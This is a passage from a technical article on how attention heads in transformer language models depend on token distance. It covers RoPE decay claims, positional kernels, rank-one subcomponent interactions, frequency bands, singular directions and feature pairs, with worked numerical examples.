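| 2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 1 and 3 (each) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.000 |

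At the original scale, the profile is nearly flat. At ten times the scale, it has a clear peak at offset 2 and a smaller one at offset 8, and at thirty times, only the peak at offset 2 remains. With a longer context, offset 65 would also receive slightly more weight than offset 8. A head can increase the scale by making its queries and keys longer, since doubling the length of both multiplies the logits by four. So two heads with the same waves and phases can have very different weight profiles.

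### Does RoPE make attention decay with distance?

Many papers state that RoPE makes attention fall as distance grows. The claim comes from Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE and offered this as one of its advantages. Their argument sets an upper limit on the size of the logit. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) restates this limit, and *CoMemo* (2025) derives it step by step.

Treat each pair of arrows as a complex number $h_f$ with size $A_f$ and angle $\phi_f$. Number the pairs from 1 to $n$, set $h_{n+1} = 0$, and let $S_j(\Delta) = \sum_{f=1}^{j} e^{\mathrm{i}\theta_f\Delta}$ be the sum of the first $j$ rotations. Rearranging the logit by a technique called Abel summation, the discrete version of integration by parts, gives

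$$\Big|\sum_f A_f \cos(\theta_f\Delta+\phi_f)\Big| \;\le\; \max_f |h_{f+1}-h_f| \;\sum_j |S_j(\Delta)|$$

The first factor depends only on the query and key, and the second only on distance. At offset 0 all the rotations point the same way and add up. At larger offsets they point in different directions and partly cancel, so the limit tends to fall.

However, the logit can rise even as its limit falls. In the worked example, between offsets 0 and 2, the limit drops from 9.4 to 6.5 while the logit rises from 1.56 to 3.00. The limit applies to the logit's absolute value, and if a logit of −5 rises towards zero with distance, the token gains attention.

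The usual illustration of decay sets every entry of the query and key to 1, which the formula does not require. This makes all amplitudes equal and all phases zero, so the logit is proportional to $\sum_f \cos(\theta_f\Delta)$, which declines with distance, with some oscillation. With very many frequencies and a base of 10,000, the average cosine is about 0.68 at offset 10, 0.44 at offset 100 and 0.19 at offset 1,000. Each tenfold increase in distance lowers the average by about 25% of its value at offset 0, or about 18% with a base of 500,000.

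Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, argue that these constant vectors are unrealistic and that decay is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE works. They give two counterexamples. If queries and keys are independent random vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected logit is zero at every offset, because rotating a Gaussian vector gives another with the same distribution. And for any nonzero query and any offset $r$, there is a key that makes the logit largest at $r$. To construct it, they take a copy of the query and rotate each pair by $r\theta_f$, which gives

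$$s(\Delta) \propto \sum_f |q_f|^2 \cos\big(\theta_f(\Delta - r)\big)$$

This generalizes the method of the worked example to any offset $r$. All the cosines equal 1 at $\Delta = r$ and, for the usual frequencies, at no other offset. Barbero and colleagues also show that for offsets 0 and 1, long enough vectors bring the attention weight at that offset as close to 1 as desired, for texts up to a fixed length. A single head without position encoding cannot do this. If a text consists of a start token followed by the same word twice, both copies have identical keys, so neither can receive more than half the attention.

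Random Gaussian vectors are no more realistic than constant ones, but the disagreement is easier to resolve once we average the logit formula. If queries and keys vary independently of each other, with means $\mu_q$ and $\mu_k$, the expected logit is

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\Delta)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_f |\mu_{q,f}|\,|\mu_{k,f}| \cos(\theta_f\Delta + \bar\phi_f)$$

where $\bar\phi_f$ is the angle between the two mean arrows in pair $f$. The shape of the average profile depends on these means.

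| Mean query and mean key | Expected logit as the offset grows |
|---|---|
| Both zero, as in the Gaussian case | Zero throughout |
| Equal, with the same length in every pair | Falls overall, with waves |
| Opposite, with the same length in every pair | Rises overall, with waves |
| Key equal to the query rotated by $r\theta_f$ in each pair | Peaks at offset $r$ |

So the question is what the means look like in trained models, and RoPE itself does not settle it.

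### High and low frequencies in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the query and key arrows in Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 128 frequencies per head, to find out which frequencies a trained model uses. The product of the two lengths is the amplitude, so a frequency with short arrows can contribute little. The average lengths over 10 Shakespeare quotations were much greater at low frequencies in every layer. Prompts in Italian, Chinese and Python gave similar patterns, as did Llama 3.1 8B.

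The main exceptions were in the first and last layers, where some heads relied on the highest frequencies. These heads attended to the current or the previous token regardless of its content. Barbero and colleagues checked whether they worked like the construction above by comparing each logit with its maximum possible value, which requires the query and key to line up perfectly after rotation. For a first-layer head that attends to the current token, the logits were 70% to 81% of the maximum over six tokens. For the first layer's previous-token head, they were only 18% to 45% over seven tokens, so that head resembles the construction much less closely.

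Low frequencies are better suited to matching content because they barely rotate the query and key pairs over short distances. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the special token that begins each text. A pair with a frequency of about 0.0002 radians per token helps the head distinguish this start token from ordinary tokens. After division by $\sqrt{d_k} = 16$, the pair adds about 1.6 to the start token's logit and subtracts about 5.3 from those of ordinary tokens. Across Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, the pair turns by only 1.64 radians, about a quarter of a circle. Applying rotations up to this size to the vectors Barbero and colleagues report leaves the start token's contribution positive and the others negative at every offset.

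In a long enough text, even the slowest pair would turn far enough to spoil the match. Barbero and colleagues proved this for a head with a single frequency. They then trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with the slowest quarter of the pairs left unrotated. On Wikipedia text, this version had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 4.441, compared with 4.463 for standard RoPE and 4.859 with no position encoding. On a second dataset, the modified and standard versions performed almost identically. The improvement is small, but if RoPE succeeded because of slow decay over long distances, removing the slowest rotations should have made performance worse.

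### Newer analyses of RoPE's distance bias

Later work has mostly derived decay under more specific assumptions. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) holds the match between query and key content fixed and proves that the expected RoPE logit falls roughly with the logarithm of distance. This extends the constant-vector result to random vectors that are aligned on average. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) considers only coordinates that rotate slowly and also finds decay within a layer, but over several layers the causal mask counteracts this decay by increasing the influence of early tokens.

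Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, define RoPE's "intrinsic distance bias" as the logit averaged over the content of the query and key, up to a constant factor. They prove that this bias is higher for some nearby tokens than for very distant ones if a coefficient $\mu$ is positive at the nearby distance and certain averages stay bounded. A positive $\mu$ means that the cosine part of the average logit has the same sign as the plain sum of cosines, as it would with constant vectors. In a 7-billion-parameter RoPE model, $\mu$ was positive for all 1,000 pairs of positions they sampled, which were up to 64,000 tokens apart, and its minimum was about 1.07. This is evidence that the content of trained queries and keys does not average out as it does in the Gaussian example.

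However, the theorem only compares offsets between 1 and $b^{1/4}/8$ with offsets greater than $b$. For a base of 500,000, the nearby group consists of offsets 2 and 3, and the distant group starts beyond half a million tokens. The theorem does not cover the offsets of hundreds or thousands of tokens in between, where most measured profiles lie. Wang and colleagues also prove that the bias keeps swinging between clearly positive and clearly negative values at extreme distances. A sum of waves that starts high eventually comes close to its starting value again, as the worked example did at offset 65.

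The stronger version of the claim is still common. *Beyond Real* (2025) states that attention between any query and key decreases on average with distance. *Beyond Sequential Distance* states that cancellation between the waves strictly drives attention down, and uses this to explain why models that describe images attend less and less to the image as their answers get longer. The upper limit does not support that inference. Attention to the image could also fall because a longer answer adds more tokens to the softmax.

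*Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) goes further and assumes that, apart from attention sinks, weights fall at least exponentially with distance. It reports that logits fall linearly or more slowly. For a single query, a linear fall in logits gives an exponential fall in weights, as with ALiBi, but a logarithmic fall of the form $-a\log\Delta$ gives weights proportional to $\Delta^{-a}$, which shrink far more slowly. If $a = 1$, weights fall by a factor of 10 between offsets 10 and 100, and by another factor of 10 between offsets 100 and 1,000. An exponential that matched the first drop would fall by a factor of $10^{10}$ over the second interval. Treating RoPE as a kind of ALiBi can therefore greatly underestimate attention to distant tokens.

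### When one curve can stand for a whole head

Since amplitudes and phases vary with the tokens, a RoPE head has a different curve for each query-key pair. If the head's queries all point in nearly the same direction before rotation, and so do its keys, these curves are nearly the same. We can then replace every query with the mean query and every key with the mean key to get a single positional kernel for the head.

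*TriAttention* (2026) uses this idea to save memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and the method predicts which of them it can discard. To measure how tightly a head's queries cluster, the paper divides the length of the mean query by the mean length of the queries:

$$R = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[q]\|}{\mathbb{E}[\|q\|]}$$

$R$ is 1 if all the queries point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out. The same formula works for keys. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 84.7% of heads had an $R$ above 0.95. The average $R$ was almost identical on mathematics, code and chat (0.977 to 0.980), so the clustering is not specific to one type of text.

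The paper then tested whether the mean vectors predict real logits, in four steps:

1. Calculate each head's mean query and mean key, before rotation, on a calibration dataset.
2. Put these means into the cosine formula to get a predicted curve for the head.
3. Run the model on a sequence of about 10,000 tokens and, for each query, record the actual logits at offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
4. Compute the correlation between each query's logits and the predicted curve, then average over queries.

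The average correlation was 0.72 for the first head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. The mean over all heads was above 0.5 in each of three models, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. These results support a weaker claim than the conclusion in *TriAttention* that the curve "accurately predicts attention patterns".

| Share of heads | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.5 | 53.5% | 51.6% |
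| Correlation above 0.7 | 13.0% | 23.1% |
| Correlation above 0.9 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| $R$ above 0.95 | 84.7% | 96.6% |

The head with a correlation of 0.72 is in the top 13% for its model. A correlation of 0.7 means the curve accounts for only about half of the variance in a query's logits at the sampled offsets. Nearly half of the heads are below 0.5, although most have tightly clustered vectors.

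Queries can vary more than a high $R$ suggests. If every query deviates sideways from the mean by a third of the mean's length, $R$ is still 0.95. When vectors are long, deviations of that size can change a logit by several points, which is enough to decide which token gets the most attention. Much of the product of the mean query and mean key may also come from slowly rotating pairs that add nearly the same amount at every offset, and adding the same amount to every key's logit does not change the softmax.

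This test is also stricter than comparing the curve with a head's average profile, because the words at each offset differ from query to query, and averaging over many texts removes some of that noise. Even the average profile may not match the curve exactly in natural text, because queries and keys are not independent. If a head matches nouns to adjectives, its keys at offset 1 will fit its queries better than the mean vectors fit each other. But correlation is a lenient measure because it ignores scale. A predicted curve with the right shape but a tenth of the right height would have a correlation of 1, yet the softmax would turn it into a very different weight profile, as the worked example showed.

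*TriAttention* also gives practical evidence that the wave formula is useful. With storage limited to 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 42.1% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Without the cosine-based score, the method relied only on a score based on vector length, and the model solved 18.8%. However, the cosine-based score combines the mean query with each token's actual key, so it measures content as well as distance, and the improvement does not show that a single curve per head would have been enough.

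## How is distance dependence measured for one part of a head?

A single distance curve fits many heads poorly, as the correlations for Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7-Flash showed. This may be because a head can do several jobs, each with its own relation to distance. Researchers have therefore started to split the query and key matrices into simpler parts and measure distance dependence for each part. A part can span several heads, because heads can also share a job.

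### Why a head can be the wrong unit

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early-layer head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 does at least three unrelated things. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret". Finally, it attends from a newline to a previous newline, which helps the model compute the current line's width.

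In these examples, years and split words produce attention at offset 1, while newlines produce attention at an offset equal to the line's length. If most lines are about 15 tokens long, the head's distance profile should have a peak at 1 and a broader bump around 15. We could not tell from the curve that different kinds of tokens produce the peak and the bump.

To check whether the three behaviors are also distinct inside the head, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs with the largest outputs and looked for the main directions in which the head's queries, keys and outputs vary. The behaviors formed separate clusters in all three. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and they note that a more direct test would split the head into several heads, one per behavior, and check that together they reproduce the original. Another head in the same model also seems to have several behaviors,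 since it selects answers to multiple-choice questions and responds to sentiment labels and dialogue, but its activations form one continuous cloud. Their best guess is that this head has one general job, copying content that the model has marked as relevant.

There is also evidence that one job can span several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each replacement consists of many learned features, each of which moves information using its own mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They describe the work as preliminary. The method reuses the original heads' attention patterns, so it can show which heads work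 together but not why they attend at a particular distance.

### Splitting a matrix into subcomponents

To explain the attention pattern itself, we have to take apart the query and key matrices. The subcomponents of Braun and colleagues, a team led from the interpretability company Goodfire, make this possible. Each one is the product of two vectors, $U_c V_c^\top$, and a weight matrix is approximately the sum of its subcomponents:

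$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

For an input $x$, a subcomponent outputs $(V_c \cdot x)\,U_c$. The number $V_c \cdot x$, called the subcomponent's activation, measures how far the input points along $V_c$. The subcomponent is called "rank one" because its output is always a multiple of $U_c$.

We can write any matrix as a sum like this in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. For each token, a separate network estimates every subcomponent's causal importance, which is how necessary it is on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method shrinks the unnecessary subcomponents by varying amounts and penalizes any change in the model's output. Some of these amounts are random, and an optimizer chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Another penalty reduces the number of subcomponents each token needs.

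The small model has four layers of six heads, 67 million parameters, RoPE and a context of 512 tokens. Of its 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 stayed in use, and each token position needed 205 on average. The attention case studies focus on layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0), where 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents stayed in use. Each subcomponent is labeled with its matrix and a number, as in q:316 for a query and k:329 for a key.

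The query matrix stacks the weights of all six heads. A query subcomponent therefore has one vector $V_{Q,c}$, shared by all the heads, and a vector $U_{Q,c}$ with a separate slice $U^h_{Q,c}$ for each head $h$. The same words activate the subcomponent in every head, but its dependence on distance can differ between heads. Judging by the size of these slices, no query or key subcomponent in layer 1 is confined to a single head.

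### Static Interaction Strength

A query subcomponent affects attention only in combination with a key subcomponent. The Static Interaction Strength measures how much a pair of them would add to a head's logit at each offset. It starts from the dot product of their output vectors in that head:

$$U^{h\top}_{Q,c}\, U^h_{K,c'}$$

This number has an arbitrary scale. If we double $U_{Q,c}$ and halve $V_{Q,c}$, the subcomponent stays the same but the dot product doubles. Multiplying by the lengths of the two $V$ vectors removes this ambiguity:

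$$\|V_{Q,c}\|\,\|V_{K,c'}\|\; U^{h\top}_{Q,c}\, U^h_{K,c'}$$

The next step adds distance, using the matrix $R_\Delta$ for RoPE's relative rotation at offset Δ:

$$\|V_{Q,c}\|\,\|V_{K,c'}\|\; U^{h\top}_{Q,c}\, R_\Delta\, U^h_{K,c'}$$

The sign is still arbitrary, because reversing both $U_{Q,c}$ and $V_{Q,c}$ also leaves the subcomponent unchanged. Braun and colleagues settle it using data. They take the tokens for which a subcomponent is causally important, average its activation over them, and keep only the sign of the average, written here as $\epsilon_c$. The full formula is

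$$S^h_{c,c'}(\Delta) = \epsilon_c\,\epsilon_{c'}\,\|V_{Q,c}\|\,\|V_{K,c'}\|\; U^{h\top}_{Q,c}\, R_\Delta\, U^h_{K,c'}$$

The value is positive if the pair usually raises the logit at that offset and negative if the pair usually lowers it. Everything except the two signs comes from the model's weights.

Like any RoPE logit, $S$ is a sum of cosine waves, but here their amplitudes and phases are fixed because $U_{Q,c}$ and $U_{K,c'}$ do not depend on the tokens. The pair therefore has one distance curve per head, and the tokens can change only its scale and sign.

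### Data-Dependent Interaction Strength

To find out what a pair adds to the logit for two actual tokens, we multiply by the two activations:

$$D^h_{c,c'}(i,j) = (V_{Q,c}\cdot x_i)\;\big(U^{h\top}_{Q,c}\, R_{i-j}\, U^h_{K,c'}\big)\;(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_j)$$

This is the Data-Dependent Interaction Strength. Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the query and key positions, after the normalization that comes before the attention layer. The relation to the static version is simple:

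$$D^h_{c,c'}(i,j) = S^h_{c,c'}(i-j)\; a_c(x_i)\; a_{c'}(x_j), \qquad a_c(x) = \epsilon_c\,\frac{V_c\cdot x}{\|V_c\|}$$

For example, if a pair has a static strength of 2 at offset 1, and $a$ is 1.5 for the query token and 0.5 for the key token, the pair adds 1.5 to the logit. If $a$ were −0.5 for the key token, the pair would subtract 1.5.

Adding up all the pairs gives back the head's logit, except for the constant factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$:

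$$s^h_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{c,c'} D^h_{c,c'}(i,j)$$

With 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, a layer 1 head has 720 pairs. The sum is approximate because the subcomponents do not add up exactly to the original matrices. Braun and colleagues store the difference as a remainder, and including it makes the sum exact.

### A toy head with two pairs

Suppose a head has only two active pairs of subcomponents. The "distance pair" is equally active on every token and adds 4 to the logit at offset 1, 2 at offset 2, 1 at offset 3 and nothing further back. The "comma pair" adds 3 to the logit of any comma, wherever it is. The query can attend to six earlier tokens, and the one at offset 5 is a comma. (We leave out offset 0 and the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$.)

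| Offset | Distance pair | Comma pair | Logit | Weight, distance pair only | Weight, both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.806 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 5 (comma) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.231 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

The contributions add up before the softmax, so we can say exactly how much of each logit comes from each pair. We can't split up the attention weights this way after the softmax. For example, the comma pair alone would give the comma a weight of 0.80, but the comma gets only 0.23 in the full head because the token at offset 1 has a higher logit.

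The comma pair's effect on the weights also depends on distance, although its contribution to the logit does not. At offset 5, the pair raises the comma's weight by 0.22. If the comma were at offset 3, the pair would raise its weight by 0.42 (from 0.04 to 0.46), and at offset 1 by 0.18 (from 0.81 to 0.99). In all three cases, the pair multiplies the odds of attending to the comma (its weight divided by the total weight on all other tokens) by $e^3$, or about 20.

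If the comma pair were equally active on every token, it would add 3 to every logit and the softmax would cancel it. The distance pair is active on every token, but it still affects attention because its contribution varies with the offset.

### Previous-token attention in several heads

The pair q:316 and k:329 resembles the toy head's distance pair. In layer 1, q:316 is causally important at 96.7% of token positions and k:329 at 99.8%. Their Static Interaction Strength is highest at small offsets and becomes weak or negative at larger ones.

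Both have their largest weights in head 1, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and is the layer's clearest previous-token head. But the same kind of curve appears in other heads. Most of these also give the previous token substantial attention, though head 4 does not.

When Braun and colleagues ablated q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent in the layer made no distinguishable difference. They also removed only the interaction between q:316 and k:329 from the logits on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared across the heads.

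The second test is more specific because it removes a single interaction. Ablating q:316 removes its interactions with all 48 key subcomponents, so that alone cannot show that k:329 is the partner that matters. The second test can show this, but it measures only how the attention pattern changes, not how the model's predictions would change.

Both subcomponents are important almost everywhere, so their interaction is probably close to a positional kernel. It would be exactly a positional kernel if both activations were constant. Causal importance does not guarantee constant activations, because a subcomponent can be necessary for two tokens while its activation is twice as large for one of them.

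Several heads may attend to the same recent tokens because they copy different information. Each head can read from only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Braun and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. They found about as much overlap as random matrices would produce, or slightly less, which they consider weak evidence that the heads divide up the information instead of duplicating it.

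### Punctuation further back

The query subcomponent q:316 also interacts with k:119, which is causally important for 16% of tokens and responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". In several heads, including head 1, this pair's static strength is greatest at larger offsets, roughly the opposite of the pattern with k:329.

Head 1 is therefore more than a previous-token head. The same query subcomponent favors nearly any recent token, but only certain tokens further back. A distance profile for the whole head combines these two effects, so the larger can easily hide the smaller.

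On individual prompts, this interaction contributes to attention to earlier periods, commas and newlines, at a range that differs between heads. Head 4 can attend to them at quite large offsets. Heads 0 and 5 attend to those a few tokens back, and head 2 attends only weakly to very recent ones. In head 1, the interaction seems mainly to increase attention from punctuation tokens to themselves.

The static curve for head 1 would suggest a different result. Braun and colleagues mention competition from other pairs as a possible reason why most heads attend to punctuation only when it is fairly recent. The toy head shows how this could happen. The comma pair's contribution of 3 was enough to draw most of the attention when the pair acted alone, but not when a nearby token had a logit of 4.

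### An "it is" detector that works at long range

A third case involves words that are usually adjacent. The query subcomponent q:308 activates on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", and the key subcomponent k:218 activates on "it". Together they make the verb attend to "it", mostly in head 3 and less so in head 5. Another key subcomponent, k:485, has a similar role for "there" and "here", and partly for "it".

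q:308 activates strongly on most linking verbs, but it is usually causally important only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before. In "he was", for example, it may be strongly active without being necessary, because no matching key subcomponent is active on "he".

The detector is not very selective about distance. Its static strength varies with the offset, but it often adds a lot to the logit even when the two words are far apart and unrelated. In some prompts, a verb near the end attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

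As with nouns and adjectives, word order alone could make the average attention from this pair look like a preference for short distances. We can check for this without finding suitable sentences by inspecting the static curve at large offsets.

### What the static curve leaves out

Static Interaction Strength does not account for how often or how strongly a pair is active. A pair whose curve reaches high values may have little effect on average if its two subcomponents rarely respond to tokens in the same text. The data-dependent version accounts for this, but only for the texts we examine.

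Taking the sign from an average can also cause problems. Braun and colleagues saw some evidence that, in some decompositions, a single subcomponent served two unrelated computations, one when its activation was positive and the other when it was negative. The static curve for such a subcomponent would be upside down whenever its activation had the less typical sign. They added a training penalty to discourage this mixing.

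The curve also describes logits, so its overall height is hard to interpret. Because each head has its own softmax, comparing heights across heads requires standardizing them first.

The sum of the pairs would equal the logit for any way of splitting the matrices into rank-one pieces, so an accurate sum isn't evidence that these subcomponents are the right pieces. That evidence has to come from ablations, and the results are mixed.

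With all subcomponents active, the decomposed model has a prediction loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the subcomponents that the method classifies as important, the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model reached that loss after 8% to 12% of its training compute.

Robustness to the most damaging ablations is also limited. When an optimizer had 20 steps to find a harmful way to shrink the subcomponents the method labels unimportant, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original predictions was 0.83 (zero means they are identical). With 160 steps, it was 25.3. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but these figures suggest that some of these subcomponents can still matter in combination.

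These case studies come from one layer of one small model, and "long range" there means at most 511 tokens. They show that a distance curve can belong to part of a head and recur across several heads. It is not yet known how common this is in large models.

### Rotary frequency bands

An older approach uses the pairs of coordinates that RoPE rotates, often called frequency bands. *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) splits each logit into one contribution $g_f$ per rotary frequency. This split is exact and requires no training. In most heads of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the largest contributions came from low frequencies, which fits Barbero and colleagues' later measurements of Gemma.

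To relate frequency to distance, they calculated a "dominant dimension" for each pair of tokens:

$$\text{dominant dimension} = \sum_{f} f\,\frac{e^{g_f}}{\sum_{m} e^{g_m}}$$

The bands are numbered from 0, the fastest, to 63, the slowest in these models, so a high dominant dimension means that slow rotations contribute most. For each token in 17 prompts, Hong and colleagues took the 100 keys with the highest logits, averaged the dominant dimension at each offset, and measured the rank correlation between that average and distance. They called heads with a strong correlation "Positional Heads".

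In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to 64,000-token contexts, setting the outputs of the top 5% or 10% of these heads to zero clearly reduced performance on questions about long documents. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had no significant effect.

However, this does not show that the rotations cause the correlation. When Hong and colleagues removed the rotation from the calculation, the plots hardly changed for distances below 4,000 tokens, the length used in the model's original training. Below that length, the correlation seems to come mostly from which queries and keys occur at each distance. Like mean attention distance, the dominant dimension is an average, so it can fall in a band that contributes nothing.

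This approach treats position as a set of separate waves. That is mathematically correct, but a band is rarely a complete mechanism because a sharp peak requires several frequencies. Bands may be more useful as a second step, for example to find which frequencies make the q:316 and k:329 curve fall with distance.

### Singular directions of the query-key matrix

Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces. It can be applied to the combined query-key matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ and gives

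$$x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

Each singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of a match between a query direction $u_k$ and a key direction $v_k$. The $u_k$ are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$. Subcomponents do not have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives theoretical and experimental reasons to expect these directions to match features that the head uses. In selected heads of Pythia-160M, one to four directions typically accounted for the attention to a token.

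They also account for competition between keys, which a plain split of the logit ignores. They subtract the average logit of the other keys from the attended key's logit, then break the difference into its parts. In the toy head, the comma has a logit of 3 and the other five keys average 1.4, so the difference is 1.6. The comma pair contributes 3 and the distance pair contributes −1.4, because the distance pair adds more to the other keys' logits, on average, than to the comma's. The same subtraction would work for subcomponents or frequency bands.

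With RoPE, a head no longer has one query-key matrix but a different one for each offset:

$$M(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K$$

Franco and colleagues and *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both write out this family of matrices and then use the singular directions at offset 0. At that offset, each query direction interacts only with its own key direction. At other offsets, the rotation can also make other pairs interact, such as $u_1$ and $v_2$, so following only the matching pairs may miss part of the logit. Recalculating the directions at every offset avoids these cross terms, but then the strongest direction at offset 1 may be unrelated to the strongest one at offset 50.

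A small experiment suggests that offset 0 can still be a reasonable starting point. Franco and colleagues trained a toy head with five rotary frequencies on contexts of 16 tokens. Three pairs of features were supposed to attract attention at any distance, and a fourth to follow a cosine at the second-fastest frequency. The singular directions at offset 0 lined up with all four pairs. Training placed the position-independent features in the three slowest bands and the position-dependent pair in the band with the matching frequency. The slowest band turns by less than 0.4 radians over the context. The test was favorable because the position-dependent target was a single wave that one band could reproduce exactly.

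Sanyal and colleagues use singular directions to find redundant parts of a head. Their importance score multiplies each singular value by a measure of how much tokens vary along the two directions:

$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x\cdot u_k)\,\mathrm{Var}(x\cdot v_k)}$$

A direction along which all tokens have the same value gets a score of zero. This makes sense without RoPE, because the direction adds the same amount to every logit and the softmax cancels it. With RoPE, as the paper acknowledges, the direction adds an amount that depends on the distance between tokens but not on which tokens they are.

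Losing this fixed positional bias may be acceptable when compressing a model. Removing low-scoring directions from four layers that the method had flagged in Llama-2-7B raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.58, while doing the same in four other layers raised it to 8.11. But using the score to remove directions could discard the bias we want to find when measuring distance dependence. The toy head's distance pair would score zero, although it produces the whole peak at offset 1.

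### Pairs of features

Anthropic's approach starts from the contents of the residual stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Writing both the query and the key position in this way splits the logit into pairs of features:

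$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j = \sum_{f,g} z_f(i)\,z_g(j)\; d_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $z_f(i)$ is its strength at position $i$. The result is easier to read than a list of singular directions, because each feature has a description based on the texts that activate it.

For example, when a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". It does this partly through heads that attend from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. The largest contributions to these heads' attention logits come from "first name" features at the query and "title preceding name" features at the key.

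This explains why "Sally" matches "Aunt" but not why the two have to be close. Kamath and colleagues ignore position in this example, but they point out that if a text contained several names with titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title. The formula above doesn't include the rotation used in RoPE, but they expect the method to extend to models that use it.

The natural extension would be to insert $R_\Delta$ between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$. Each pair of features would then have its own distance curve, much like a pair of subcomponents, but there would be far more pairs. Luger and colleagues use a dictionary of 10 million features, which allows $10^{14}$ pairs, so in practice researchers examine the features active on particular tokens.

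Some features also contain positional information. In a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" at the query match features for "token after 'Mary'" at the key. An earlier head must have moved the information about "Mary" one token forward. The later head can then attend to "Sue" by matching features, without using its distance, so the curve for this feature pair could be flat even though the whole mechanism depends on word order.

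Descriptions of features do not always predict what a head will do on new inputs. For the head that joins the two parts of a year, the feature pairs suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Similarly, varying the distance between two fixed words would test whether a match between features still produces strong attention at other distances.

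## Is a profile caused by position or by the words themselves?

The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of 1776 attends from "776" to "1". These tokens are always adjacent, so this part of the head's attention falls at offset 1, as a previous-token head's does. A distance profile cannot show whether the head attends to "1" because it is the previous token or because it is a "1".

Suppose that in some set of texts, "776" always has "1" at offset 1 and "the" at offset 4. Heads with three different rules could give these keys the same logits:

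| Rule | "1" at offset 1 | "the" at offset 4 | "1" at offset 4 | "the" at offset 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to offset 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Attend to "1" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Attend to "1", but only at offset 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The texts contain only the combinations in the first two columns of numbers, where the heads are identical. To tell the heads apart, we need inputs with the other combinations.

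Luger and colleagues varied the year while the offset stayed at 1. The head attended strongly only up to 1986, so the words matter here. But the researchers never moved "1" away from the digits after it, so the head's attention could still depend on having both the right token and the right offset.

### Joining split words

Heads that join the pieces of words are common. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that in twelve language models, a few early heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of a split word.

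*From Tokens to Words* (2024) kept the offset at 1 and compared two kinds of token pairs. In the first two or three layers, the second piece of a two-token word attended to the first piece much more than single-token words attended to the token before them. But attention from single-token words also peaked early, so being part of the same word explains only some of the attention at offset 1.

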